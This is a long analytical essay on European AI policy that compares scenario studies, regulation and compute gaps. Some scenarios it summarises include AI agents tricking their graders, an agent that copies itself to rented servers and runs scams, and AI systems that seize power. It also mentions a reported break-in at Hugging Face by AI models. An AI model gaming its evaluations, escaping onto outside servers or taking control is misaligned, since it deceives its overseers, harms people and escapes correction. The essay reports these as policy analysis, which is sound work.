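The EU has added some AI rules while loosening others. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse. Duties to label AI-made content began in August, although systems already on the market had until December to add machine-readable marks. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code on labelling. The marks may spread further beyond the EU than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. The two were considering a notice at the start of a chat, which a company can show only to Europeans, but pictures and recordings cross borders, so it may be simpler to mark all of them.

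### Who copied the law, and who did without Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law similar to the EU's AI Act. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk systems, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000. Vietnam passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill a year earlier. This fits the prediction that the EU's law would spread mainly to countries smaller than the two AI powers. It does not prove that Brussels was the source, because governments facing the same problem may reach similar answers by themselves.

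In the United States, the pattern is also close to what Siegmann and Anderljung expected. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, both of which the EU code of practice had covered two months earlier. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged that the federal government opposes international regulation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

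Britain has no general AI law, and Japan passed one in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines. China required labels on AI-made content from September 2025, eleven months before the EU did. Siegmann and Anderljung had noted that China was regulating some kinds of AI before Europe.

Companies have withheld AI products from the EU several times, mostly for a few months. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features from European iPhones, then released most of them there in April 2025. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February 2025, less than three months after its American launch. Meta went further in 2024, when the licence for its image-reading Llama models barred people and companies based in the EU from using them directly.

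All of these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for large platforms), and privacy rules caused much of the other trouble. The cases still show that companies can practically withhold products from the EU and that the market usually draws them back. A delay of a few months mattered little in 2023, but it would matter much more if AI advanced as fast as in *AI 2027*.

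### The rule-maker in American and British scenarios

Foreign scenario writers make surprisingly little use of the idea that the EU is the world's regulator, given how often Europeans describe it that way. The idea has almost no part in *AI 2027* or Plan A.

The British government's science office, GO-Science, prepared its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It used much the same method as the Centre for Future Generations, with five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how well countries cooperate, and a final vote among experts. The five final scenarios range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which a company launches what looks like AGI.

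None of the five stories names the EU or Europe. The AI Act appears only in the chapter on evidence, in a short passage and a table of international initiatives. The team deliberately left out new government measures so that British officials could test their own policies against each story. That explains only part of the omission, because for British officials an EU law is an outside condition rather than one of their own policies. In "AI 'Wild West'", Britain struggles to regulate products from many countries, and the problem would have been quite different if companies had already been following EU rules.

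Global Trends 2040, a long-range assessment published by the US National Intelligence Council in 2021, gives Europe a bigger role, but not in AI. In one of its five scenarios, "Tragedy and Mobilization", a climate-driven food catastrophe leads the EU and China to head a worldwide coalition that reforms international institutions. The EU, with Chinese help, makes rules for others on the environment, resources and poverty. In another scenario, "Separate Silos", the EU is the centre of one of several blocs that trade mainly within themselves. That would weaken the Brussels effect, since fewer companies would sell both in Europe and elsewhere.

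### Pages and gigawatts

The most detailed scenario by a non-European in which Europe is the rule-maker is *Brussels 2031*, a parody of *Europe 2031* that the American writer Tim Hwang published in 2026. A chart beside the story shows the pages of AI rules and guidance that Europe produces rising substantially, while the gigawatts of AI compute that it builds do not rise much.

Most of the first part retells real events. Hwang notes, for example, that the Commission needed 140 pages of guidelines to explain four pages of bans, addressed to companies "who were not doing the things". The fictional part continues the same procedures to 2031. In it, Europe's first AI company worth more than a billion euros fills in compliance forms, and its best laboratory quietly moves its training runs to Montreal. Europe ends up with 700 strategy documents and 11 working data centres.

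In one episode, the Brussels effect fails. American companies tire of separate legal disputes and release an "EU-mode", which is the usual model with outdated knowledge, a compulsory delay and answers that arrive only as PDF files. Europeans, regulators most of all, get round it with Swiss SIM cards. In Bradford's terms, the product is divisible, because companies can offer a separate version in Europe. The real duties for general-purpose models are harder to confine to one market, because they mostly concern testing, documentation and security.

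The number of pages in the chart does not show whether companies changed their behaviour, and the two lines do not show that the rules caused the shortage of compute. Csernatoni attributes Europe's weakness more to scarce funding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The regulators in Hwang's satire have to borrow the technology they regulate, which is a real problem because it is hard to judge a model without good access to it.

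None of Bradford's conditions requires Europe to have AI laboratories. The EU changed privacy practices worldwide without having a company like Google or Facebook, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to have its strongest worldwide effect on large American companies. Domestic laboratories can even make European governments less willing to regulate. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to exempt the most general models from binding rules, partly to protect Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

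Eric Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, accepts that Europe need not build "its own OpenAI" but doubts that rules are enough. In *Running the Wrong Race*, Orlowski warns that an EU dependent on foreign models, cloud services and security systems could keep its formal authority but lose the practical ability to use it. Orlowski wants Europe to invest in things that others need and cannot easily replace, such as industrial AI, robotics and methods for checking AI systems.

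Some of the missing ability would be cheap to add. Ten times as many evaluators, at a generous €200,000 each, would cost about €72 million a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of what France invests in Helios in *Europe 2031*. An alternative supply of AI would cost far more. If the Commission took a model off the market, European hospitals and banks that relied on it would lose it at once, while its developer might lose 15 per cent of its sales. The Commission could threaten this more credibly if those users could switch to another good model from Mistral, a second American company or a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

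## Europe's role across five futures: the Centre for Future Generations

The outcome of some scenarios that the Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025 also depends on whether Europeans have another AI model to switch to. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five stories that begin in mid-2025, each with two endings. In one ending the EU helps police a truce between the United States and China, and in another it gives in to three American companies. Several endings don't mention Europe.

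### From nine questions to ten endings

The team used the nine yes-or-no questions to arrive at about ten rough storylines. It drafted each one year by year, then took the drafts to 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding anyone with a direct tie to industry. The Centre for Future Generations lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who were working on *AI 2027* at the time, among the experts. In both projects, a leading company keeps its best model for internal use, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

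In early drafts, the arms race led to acute conflict. After some experts argued that states might act more cautiously, the team added a second ending, a long standoff. It also revised an ending of the fastest scenario when DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open-weight models. The team stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025. It considered giving each one a likelihood but decided against it.

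*The future of AI*, the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' study, places the five futures on two axes. The first is the speed of AI progress. At one end, automated research quickly leads to fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents; at the other, progress levels off and AI stays narrower. The second is concentration, which runs from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. Özcan and colleagues concede that neither axis is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate.

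The team put numbers on compute growth. In Plateau, the slowest future, the compute used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year. It grows 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in both Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Takeoff, and growth slows over time in all five. These rates are fairly close, so the futures differ more in what developers achieve with their compute than in how much they have.

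### Plateau and Big AI

In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of high-quality data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, and European governments see a chance to catch up. They announce projects worth billions of euros, often with private money from the Middle East. The leading company in one member state almost matches the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025, but the scenario doesn't mention it again.

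The two endings depend on the result of a final, huge training run by FrontierAI, the leading American company in all five stories. In "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and cheap open models spread through daily life. This ending doesn't mention Europe, but it would probably suit Europe because its laws and companies would have time to adapt.

In "Decentralised Mayhem" the run succeeds, and an American competitor publishes a similar model with protection against malicious retraining. EU governments see little reason to restrict it, because open models let them use AI in public services without sending sensitive data abroad. By December 2027 a research collective has broken the protection, and hackers use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and town halls. The EU turns ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, into a police force with emergency powers.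 The United States, the EU and China then ban open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Europe therefore helps outlaw the kind of AI it found most useful, and small companies have to buy protection from closed providers.

In the Big AI scenario, three large American companies control about 85 per cent of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Europe opens gigafactories in early 2026 with as much compute as the largest American data centres, but delays and poor coordination keep its AI 12 to 18 months behind. In the first ending, "The Agent Economy", AI does about 40 per cent of cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, and Europe plays no part.

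"Silicon Blackmail" begins when the EU tries to limit how AI companies use training data. The companies warn that they may have to offer Europeans a worse service or leave. They are only partly bluffing, because a separate European version would be expensive. European businesses warn that losing access could eliminate millions of jobs. The Brussels effect fails here because Europeans need the product more than the companies need the European market. After months of talks, the EU waters down its rules in return for small concessions on where companies store data and what they report.

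The web version of Big AI has the same assumptions and the same titles for its two endings, but Europe acts differently in both. In its "Agent Economy", the United States in effect bans the release of large open-weight models, and the EU responds by requiring every publicly funded model to be open. NimbusAI, a European company, uses a new European cluster to train a large model that rivals the best American systems in most popular tasks. One of the five big American companies carries out its threat to leave the EU, and the other four stay.

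In the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' "Silicon Blackmail", the European Commission refuses to yield. American companies begin pausing their services within weeks, and the EU struggles to keep essential digital services running.

The same assumptions therefore produce four different results for Europe. The EU does well only in the version where NimbusAI exists. Without an alternative supplier, it loses its rules if it gives in and its services if it holds out.

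### Diplomacy

Britain does more than the EU in this future. Its AI Security Institute coordinates international research, and in September 2026 it holds a security summit with Canada. Britain then proposes a joint research programme for democracies, but relations between Washington and Brussels are poor. The United States sees little point in sharing intelligence with the EU, whose AI sector is behind.

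An accident changes this in late 2027. FrontierAI's new agent, Nova, copies itself to rented servers while trying to make money for a user, and the copies steal about $140,000 through phishing and other scams. The sum is small, but the incident frightens the public. The US president asks American companies to pause new deployments, and governments agree at a summit in Washington to jointly fund safety research. The Commission pledges 35 per cent of the gigafactories' compute to this research, under a new body that people call a "CERN for AI".

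In February 2029 the most cautious American company calls for a ban on more powerful models. The American and Chinese presidents agree over a hotline to let companies continue development internally but forbid them to release anything more capable.

In the "Licensed Utopia" ending, researchers, including European academics, learn to detect and prevent deception by AI. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty in 2031 that allows licensed companies to build advanced models up to a limit. The members can raise the limit each year by a large majority, and they share the revenue from a 25 per cent tax on AI. The EU has a real vote but doesn't always win. When it later proposes keeping the models in secure public facilities, other states and the companies resist.

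In the "Unstable Pause" ending, Europe loses most of what it had to offer. Companies are no longer allowed to release their best models, so safety institutes outside the United States can study only older ones, which may not be capable enough to hide deception. The gigafactories' compute would be of limited use without the best models to test. In 2031 Washington and Beijing both begin to loosen the pause without consulting Europe.

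### Arms Race

Europe starts this future in a worse position than in Diplomacy, though its models are only about nine months behind. The United States has partly withdrawn its support for Ukraine, and European governments put defence and industry ahead of AI. Many European organisations stop using American AI tools, and some choose Chinese ones.

In 2026 the US president starts a secret project with the three leading laboratories. China responds with its own consortium and steals several American models in 2027. A month later, without warning the EU, Washington bans European makers of chipmaking machinery from selling tools or spare parts to China. It uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

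By then, European intelligence services have discovered the secret American project, and the Commission president hints at it in an angry speech. The United States threatens to withdraw all American AI products from Europe. European leaders soften their statements and announce another investment programme. In the scenario, Europe never threatens to withhold ASML's machines.

In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI and ties the offer to its plans for Taiwan. A few European states support parts of the proposal, and Britain and India try to start negotiations. The United States refuses because it has no way to check whether China would comply. In "Hot War", China then invades Taiwan, China and the United States attack each other's data centres, and Europe plays no further part in the scenario.

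Europe has its most powerful role in "Multipolar World". China blockades Taiwan instead of invading, and after a nuclear standoff the two powers agree to pause some military projects. Neither trusts the other to comply. The EU and several neutral countries offer to mediate, and their auditors move into data centres and chip factories. The auditors gain more authority with each new crisis. By early 2029 the EU is arguing that it can't monitor systems it doesn't understand. The two powers let it build its own advanced AI, on condition that they jointly oversee its supply chain, and the world divides into three blocs.

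In this scenario, Europe moves from broker to contender in less than a year, which seems too fast. Data centres take longer than that to build, and both powers would have reasons to refuse a third competitor. Europe's role as broker is easier to believe. Two rivals that can't inspect each other may well accept an outsider, although it isn't obvious why they would choose the EU over, say, Switzerland or Singapore.

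### Takeoff

In this future, American and Chinese companies regularly show their governments what their new systems can do, so European policymakers know less from the start. As relations with Washington worsen, Brussels moves closer to Beijing. By 2027 good Chinese open-weight agents are widely available, and Europe no longer sees a need for its own leading company. It concentrates on using AI responsibly and makes its code of practice easier on open models than on closed American ones.

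The EU begins to have doubts when FrontierAI and its Chinese competitor, UnboundAI, publish extremely capable open models at the end of 2027. The next year Europe leads an effort to set up a global biosecurity framework, after reports that people are training open models on biological data. UnboundAI consults EU policymakers before it releases two versions of its superintelligent system, Sage, for anyone to download. Terrorists remove the safeguards from one version and use it to design a virus. They get the DNA from a laboratory that doesn't screen its orders and lies outside the main oversight frameworks. Intelligence agencies notice just in time to prevent an epidemic, but a few people die.

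Europe has some influence up to this point and uses part of it badly. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and people mostly approve their recommendations. In "The Cognitive Revolution", humanity becomes rich under a loose world government that AI helps to coordinate. In "Loss of Control", the AI systems seize power in 2032 and later confine people to protected zones. Neither ending mentions Europe, and no government has much control in either.

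### Does Europe's role follow the two axes?

The table uses the growth factors for compute as a rough measure of speed. There is no figure for concentration, so the third column describes who leads.

| Future | Growth factor at first | Who leads | Europe's role in the two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | Many developers, some of them open | Not mentioned, after a spell as contender; regulator |
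| Big AI, original document | 3 | Three American companies | Not mentioned; regulator that gives in |
| Big AI, web version | 3 | Five American companies | Contender; regulator that holds out and loses services |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | American and Chinese companies under government limits | Member of a treaty with a vote; bystander |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | Two state projects | Bystander; broker, then contender |
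| Takeoff | 3.5 | One American and one Chinese company, with many open models | Bystander in both |

The speed of AI progress somewhat affects Europe's role. Apart from the permission it gets in "Multipolar World", Europe has a competitive company of its own only in the two slower futures, and in the fastest it ends up without influence. But its delay behind the leaders doesn't grow with speed, since European AI is nine months behind in "Arms Race" and 12 to 18 months behind in the slower "Big AI".

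The concentration of AI development explains less about Europe's role. Europe nearly catches up in Plateau, where many developers compete. Open models are also widespread in Takeoff, but there they lead Europe to give up on having an AI company of its own. Europe becomes most powerful in a world with only two important projects, because each side needs a third party to inspect the other.

The axes also don't explain why two endings of the same future turn out so differently for Europe. A more useful question is whether Europeans can get good models from someone else, which separates the NimbusAI story from both versions of "Silicon Blackmail". In Diplomacy and Arms Race, the important question is whether Washington and Beijing need other countries to make an agreement work. This pattern comes from ten stories by one small team, so it is better evidence of what the team's members believe than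 of what will happen.

### The assumptions in December 2026

Plateau's main assumption has not held. In the scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026 and reliable autonomous agents are still out of reach. In reality, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The mathematics alone would be weak evidence against Plateau, because the scenario's models also do well when a computer can check the answer. The long software tasks and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models are stronger evidence against it.

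Funding hasn't run out either, and companies keep building larger AI sites. Progress could still stop at a higher level, but Europe would then have to match much better models than those in the scenario. And no European company had almost caught up by the end of 2025. Negele and colleagues estimate that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind that December.

The Big AI scenario looks closer to the present, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google making the strongest public models. But it was too optimistic about European construction. Europe has nothing like the scenario's gigafactories, as its largest AI site is still less than a tenth the size of the biggest American ones. The scenario was also too pessimistic about China. Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the best, while the web version puts the gap at more than a year by early 2027.

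In the second half of 2026 in the Arms Race scenario, FrontierAI shows the US government a model that finds unknown software flaws by itself. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos for a similar ability slightly earlier, in April. Outsiders cannot check whether the secret state project that follows in the story has a real counterpart.

The Diplomacy scenario assumes that one alarming accident is enough to bring governments together, even if it causes little damage. The Hugging Face break-in, more than a year before Nova, partly tested that assumption. The EU has so far sent the companies formal questions, which falls far short of a joint research budget. A break-in at a company may frighten the public less than a scam that could reach anyone.

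### *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*

In December 2025 the Centre and the research institute RAND Europe published a study based on a review of about 300 sources instead of the stories. Negele and colleagues first compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models of AI progress. They then looked for shortages of compute, data or new algorithms that would make fast progress implausible. They used this evidence to set their window of 2030 to 2040, and concluded that European policymakers should take an early arrival seriously.

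Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had already gone further at a budget conference in 2025. She said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, then added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Approaching human reasoning is a looser standard than the study's definition of AGI. The study's review ended in November 2025, and fast progress since then makes the earlier dates in its window more likely.

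The Centre for Future Generations judges Europe's readiness in three areas. On awareness, it finds that governments know too little about what the most advanced AI can do. Von der Leyen's remark is consistent with this, because a leader can expect rapid progress and still lack staff who can check a company's claims.

Europe is behind in nearly every aspect of competitiveness the study examines. Its companies have too little compute, and data rules constrain them further. They receive a small share of the world's AI funding, pay much more for electricity than American companies and employ few of the top researchers. Europe does least badly on AI adoption, where its record is mixed and probably somewhat behind that of the United States. *AI Preparedness*, a later paper from the Centre for Future Generations, gives figures for two of these gaps. European companies received 6 per cent of the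 world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023, and industrial electricity cost 158 per cent more in the EU than in the United States.

Negele and colleagues find EU plans increasingly ambitious, but too small and slow for the competition and too poorly connected to deal with AGI. They fear that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline.

The Centre's main recommendation is that the European Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" along the lines of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. It would cover how Europe can profit from AGI and stay sovereign, prepare its institutions and societies, and contribute to international stability.

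A prominent report could draw the attention of heads of government to AGI, which 27 separate national strategies are unlikely to do. But the institute later wrote that Europe still has the weaknesses in capital markets and energy that Draghi's report described. A report can also be out of date by the time it appears. The Centre for Future Generations cites the Dutch government's scientific council, which spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI that doesn't mention large language models.

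### Twenty policies for all five futures

*AI Preparedness* then names concrete measures. A government that prepares for only one future may be helpless in another, so the Centre for Future Generations looked for policies that would be useful in all five. It began with more than forty candidates, mostly from its own scenarios and the study with RAND Europe. Seven staff members scored each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well it would work in each future. They also picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty, giving extra weight to those the scorers were most confident about and had chosen most often.

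Six of the twenty aim to make Europe more competitive, seven to reduce its dependence and exposure to attack, and seven to increase its influence on international rules. They range from a single capital market to the CERN-style laboratory for AI.

One of the six most urgent policies is to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay, with faster recruitment and real authority. Britain's AI Security Institute hired former OpenAI and DeepMind staff within months, while the EU's AI Office, according to the paper, mostly had to settle for more junior people. Expertise would help governments assess dangerous systems in Takeoff and Arms Race, design inspections in Diplomacy and regulate the dominant companies in Big AI. It would be worth having even in Plateau. The case is convincing because the cost is low and every other policy needs people who can carry it out.

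The paper recommends that Europe protect the chipmaking companies everyone else needs, such as ASML and its German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, rather than try to make all kinds of chips at home. A 20 per cent share of world production would cost more than €250 billion. The paper also recommends preparing responses in case another country cuts Europe off. Europe could restrict access to joint research, limit licences, or attach conditions to maintenance and software updates for machines it has already sold. EU governments would decide by qualified majority, so that nobody could put pressure on the Netherlands alone, and a common fund would compensate companies for lost sales.

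Control over maintenance would partly solve the timing problem, because losing service and spare parts would disrupt a factory much sooner than a ban on new machines would. The paper rates this policy most valuable in Arms Race and Big AI and "useful" in Takeoff, where it might influence who gets compute. The Takeoff rating is doubtful, because AI in that scenario improves faster than chip production could respond.

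The whole method also has a drawback, because it favours policies that do fairly well in every future over those that do extremely well in one. Suppose one policy is worth 2 points in each of the five futures, and another is worth 10 in Takeoff and nothing in the rest. The first looks more robust, but the second has the higher expected value if the chance of Takeoff is above 20 per cent (10 × 0.2 = 2). That comparison requires likelihoods, which change over time. Shared approval of AI products across the EU, for example, scores best in Plateau and Big AI, but Plateau has become less plausible since 2025.

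The test may also be too easy to pass. The published ratings include no future in which a policy would do harm, although the paper warns that too much public spending on compute could bring poor returns. Staff at the institute that wrote the futures also chose the candidate policies and scored them. They are unlikely to have tested policies against futures they had left out, such as one with powerful open-weight models and little misuse.

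The institute did not publish new versions of the stories with the policies in place, which would have been a harder test. In Arms Race, the EU backs down as soon as Washington threatens to withdraw its AI. If Europe could stop servicing chipmaking machines in that story, Washington might hesitate, or the break between them might come sooner and do more damage. The ratings treat each future as fixed, even though the paper says today's policies affect which future arrives.

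The scorers also rated the policies one by one, which misses how they depend on each other, a limitation noted in the annex. Yet according to the main text, the twenty work as a system and governments should not pick out a few. If each had a 90 per cent chance of adoption, independently of the others, the chance of getting all twenty would be about 12 per cent (0.9^20). The real chance is probably lower, since the single capital market, one of the paper's six most urgent measures, has the lowest score for political feasibility. A government that can carry out only five policies would find a ranking of which ones still work when the others fail more useful.

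## Europe as user of other countries' AI: Clingendael and CEPS

Most Europeans will encounter AI as users, at work, in hospital or when they apply for a permit, whoever builds the best systems. Two studies from November 2025 look mainly at Europe as a user of AI. One covers Dutch national security over the next three to five years, and the other covers European innovation and jobs in 2045.

### Three futures for Dutch security

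Clingendael, an international affairs institute in The Hague, wrote the Dutch study for the intelligence service AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. In *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025) began with four futures that experts had discussed at a workshop that spring. The futures differ in whether the Netherlands can get the newest AI and how far AI has spread through daily life. The team dropped the future most like the present, in which AI changes less and closed American and Chinese systems dominate. It wrote up the other three as short stories, each with a security analysis, and left AGI out of all of them.

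In "AI Lights Up the Port of Rotterdam", progress is slower than many had hoped, but open models are the norm and anyone can use them. Drones that constantly change course to avoid jamming blow up five container ships in Rotterdam, and the police can't tell who sent them. A Danish politician hopes the attack will win him the votes for a law on mass camera surveillance. The Netherlands has all the AI it wants and uses it to extend its lead in farming and health technology, but it must decide how much freedom to give up to protect itself from everyone else who has the same tools. The risks in the security analysis include "semi-autonomous terrorism", drone swarms that blind air traffic control, and hospitals adopting free software with hidden backdoors.

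"A Fragile Power (Im)Balance" is set around 2030, when AI agents are everywhere. The United States and China lead in military AI, but smaller countries also have competitive products. When Google's parent company Alphabet tries to buy rAIdar, a fictional Dutch maker of AI for radar, the government blocks the sale. Then the United Arab Emirates develops a cheap energy weapon against missiles, China copies it for Russia, and Ukraine's drones become useless within weeks. Dutch hospitals let AI decide where emergency patients go, which halves the wait for a first diagnosis. But some studies in the story predict that up to half of white-collar jobs could disappear before 2035, while most of the profits from AI leave the EU. Governments have to choose between raising income taxes and cutting welfare or healthcare.

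In "White Flag Festival", only the United States and China have highly advanced AI, and open models are much worse. In late 2025, President Trump tells the EU to give up Chinese technology and most of its rules on ethical AI, or lose access to American AI products. The EU gives in. By 2029 it has lost many office jobs, and when politicians propose taxing AI products, Trump threatens to leave NATO. The rivalry between the two powers has made the rest of the world "secondary terrain", in which states trade sovereignty for access to AI. Even ASML is about to leave the Netherlands. The security analysis concludes that Europe recognises its loss of influence only when it is too late to act effectively.

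The ultimatum is the weakest part of this story. It was supposed to come within weeks of publication and didn't. European governments did run into limits on access to American models in 2026, as with Claude Mythos, but they didn't face the story's all-or-nothing choice. In the story, the EU also gives in without trying to use ASML or anything else as leverage, so the story can't show whether resistance would have worked.

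A subplot about Russia is more convincing. Russia has come to depend on Chinese AI and robots, and Beijing uses "security updates" to take control of them. When some Russian regions resist, their power grids and warehouse robots stop working, and China never has to announce a cut-off. The Centre for Future Generations would like Europe to have similar power over the chipmaking machines it has sold abroad.

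Gomes and colleagues rate the impact of each future on the six interests in the Dutch national security strategy.

| Future | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Rotterdam | International legal order | The other five interests | None |
| Fragile Power (Im)Balance | None | Territory, physical safety, economy | Environment, stability at home, international legal order |
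| White Flag Festival | None | None | All six interests |

Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile with the stories. The team rates an attack on the port of Rotterdam as only a medium threat to territory and physical safety, and the possible loss of half of all white-collar jobs as only a medium threat to the economy. It rates the threat to the legal order as low in a future where states ignore or can't agree on rules for autonomous weapons. The team doesn't explain how it chose the ratings, so they are probably best read as its judgement that dependence is the worst of the three outcomes.

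Two of the seven recommendations follow directly from the stories. One is that the Netherlands and the EU should license and register advanced drones and humanoid robots. The other is that independent auditors should certify software updates for any machine that can move by itself. Certification could catch a hidden command in an update, but it wouldn't help if the supplier stopped sending updates. Other recommendations are to raise Dutch research spending from 2.23 to at least 3 per cent of GDP and to give people a right to a human judge, a human manager or human customer service. The EU was also urged to resist calls to pause the AI Act, but it has since postponed the high-risk rules.

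### How CEPS built two futures for 2045

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, held a two-day workshop with 21 experts, six of them its own staff. The outsiders included people from the OECD, LinkedIn, KPMG and the Centre for Future Generations. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, describe how the group worked with four questions:

- Do countries coordinate their AI rules, or does each go its own way?
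- Do companies or governments direct AI research?
- Do AI capabilities grow exponentially or logarithmically?
- Does AI mostly replace workers or assist them?

Logarithmic growth never stops, but each equal gain takes longer than the last. Progress between the tenth and twentieth year would only equal progress between the first and second.

The four questions allow 16 combinations. The experts voted on which answers belonged together, and most linked company-led research to exponential growth and replacement, and government-led research to slow growth and assistance. A minority objected that governments could also achieve fast progress if they pooled their resources. The vote left only the question about rules open. The organisers paired the fast future with coordinated rules and the slow one with fragmented rules, rather than the more obvious reverse, because they wanted to avoid a pure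 dystopia and a pure utopia.

This made for better discussions, but it removed the combination that looks most like late 2026, in which companies lead AI research, progress is fast, and the American government opposes international regulation. Europeans can't learn from either of the two futures how to live with all three at once.

The experts then worked back from each future to the policies that would help Europe most. Most backcasting starts from a future chosen as a goal, but the experts hadn't picked these futures as goals, so they had to make the best of each one.

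### What Europe does in each

In the fast future, companies automate most routine and cognitive work, while global standards keep AGI under control. The EU is a model for how countries can coordinate, but it is also slow and struggles to keep up with American and Chinese companies. Its main task is to share out the gains. The experts discussed a universal basic income paid for by taxes on robots, public stakes in AI companies through pension funds, and a minimum of personal AI for everyone. They also wanted a single capital market and one set of company rules that start-ups could use across the EU.

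The experts couldn't agree on how such an economy would work. If AI pushes the cost of production towards zero, it is unclear who would still invest or where profits would come from. One participant asked, "If AI makes everything cheap, does everyone become rich or bored?" Among their policies, the experts rated tax breaks for training and standards for data quality as fairly easy. They rated redistribution and shorter working hours, which the fast future most needs, as hard and long-term.

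Europe has more to do in the slow future. Governments direct research towards health, education and democratic resilience, and many small European companies depend on public contracts. Europe sells "trustworthy AI", with the AI Act as its foundation, and runs shared computing centres for researchers and small firms. Older workers who can't learn the new skills retire early, and companies that gain most from AI pay more tax. Jobs still disappear, especially office jobs that need medium-level skills, because an assistant that makes ten people more productive may leave work for only eight. One participant in an earlier session was less optimistic about Europe in a fragmented world with government-led research, and imagined that the EU could stay relevant beside the United States and China only by becoming a theme park.

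Aires Gomes and colleagues conclude that Europe's competitiveness will depend less on how fast technology advances than on how well European institutions govern AI and distribute the gains. In *Through the silicon crystal ball*, Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) call the future of European AI "less a prediction problem than a design problem". That description fits the slow future better than the fast one, in which American and Chinese companies would do much of the designing.

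The Google Foundation helped pay for this work, according to CEPS's project page, *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*. Google had announced in 2023 that CEPS would be among the first European recipients of a €5 million research fund. The speech announcing this, *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023), argued that the countries that deploy a technology best often beat the one that invents it. That view is convenient for Google, which sells AI to Europeans, and CEPS's conclusion is close to it. But there is no sign that Google influenced the results, and the experts also discussed taxes on AI profits and compulsory open-source development, either of which could cost the company a lot of money.

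### Three speeds instead of stories

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* describes only how fast AI could improve over 36 months, rather than full scenarios. It treats laws, jobs and government reactions as consequences. It gives a 5 per cent chance to a plateau, 50 per cent to progress at the recent pace and 45 per cent to acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research and AGI becomes possible. The institute stops at three years because it thinks the interactions between new capabilities, investment and institutions become too hard to untangle after that.

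Unlike the two think tanks, the institute lists events that would change its estimates. Two of these are AI completing software tasks that take a human expert more than 24 hours, and several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code. The second has now happened, so the institute's 45 per cent probability for acceleration looks too low. Yet despite promising regular updates, the institute left the probabilities unchanged in its August 2026 review, and the online version still gave scores from early 2026 as current.

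### The assumptions in late 2026

Gomes and colleagues assumed that all recent breakthroughs were in "narrow" AI, which does well only in the field it was trained for. That was debatable in 2025 and is hard to defend now that the same general models write software, find security flaws and solve famous problems in mathematics. The study's agents look realistic for 2030, perhaps even cautious, but its robots look less realistic. In "White Flag Festival", humanoids are about to take over childcare in 2029, but the appliedAI Institute reports that most humanoids run for only one to four hours on one charge, and the leading maker shipped 5,100 in 2025.

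Open models are somewhere between the Dutch scenarios. They haven't become dominant, as they do in the Rotterdam story. The best ones are some months behind the closed models, which is probably too small a gap to match "White Flag Festival", but the gap could become serious if progress accelerated.

CEPS's slow future has aged worst. In it, AI levels off at or slightly above its 2025 abilities, and systems do narrow tasks under human supervision. Like the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau, it was out of date within about a year. In the fast future, AI surpasses people across a growing range of cognitive tasks by 2045, but this has already begun, 19 years early.

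### Does 2045 hide the choices of 2026?

Exponential growth makes distant dates hard to think about. The research group METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. According to the appliedAI Institute, this length has doubled about every seven months and had reached 6 hours and 34 minutes by February 2026. At that rate it would be about 18 hours in December 2026, which fits what agents can do now, and about 230 hours by early 2029. By 2045 it would be millions of years. Nobody can plan for that number, and the experts may have struggled with the economics of the fast future for a similar reason.

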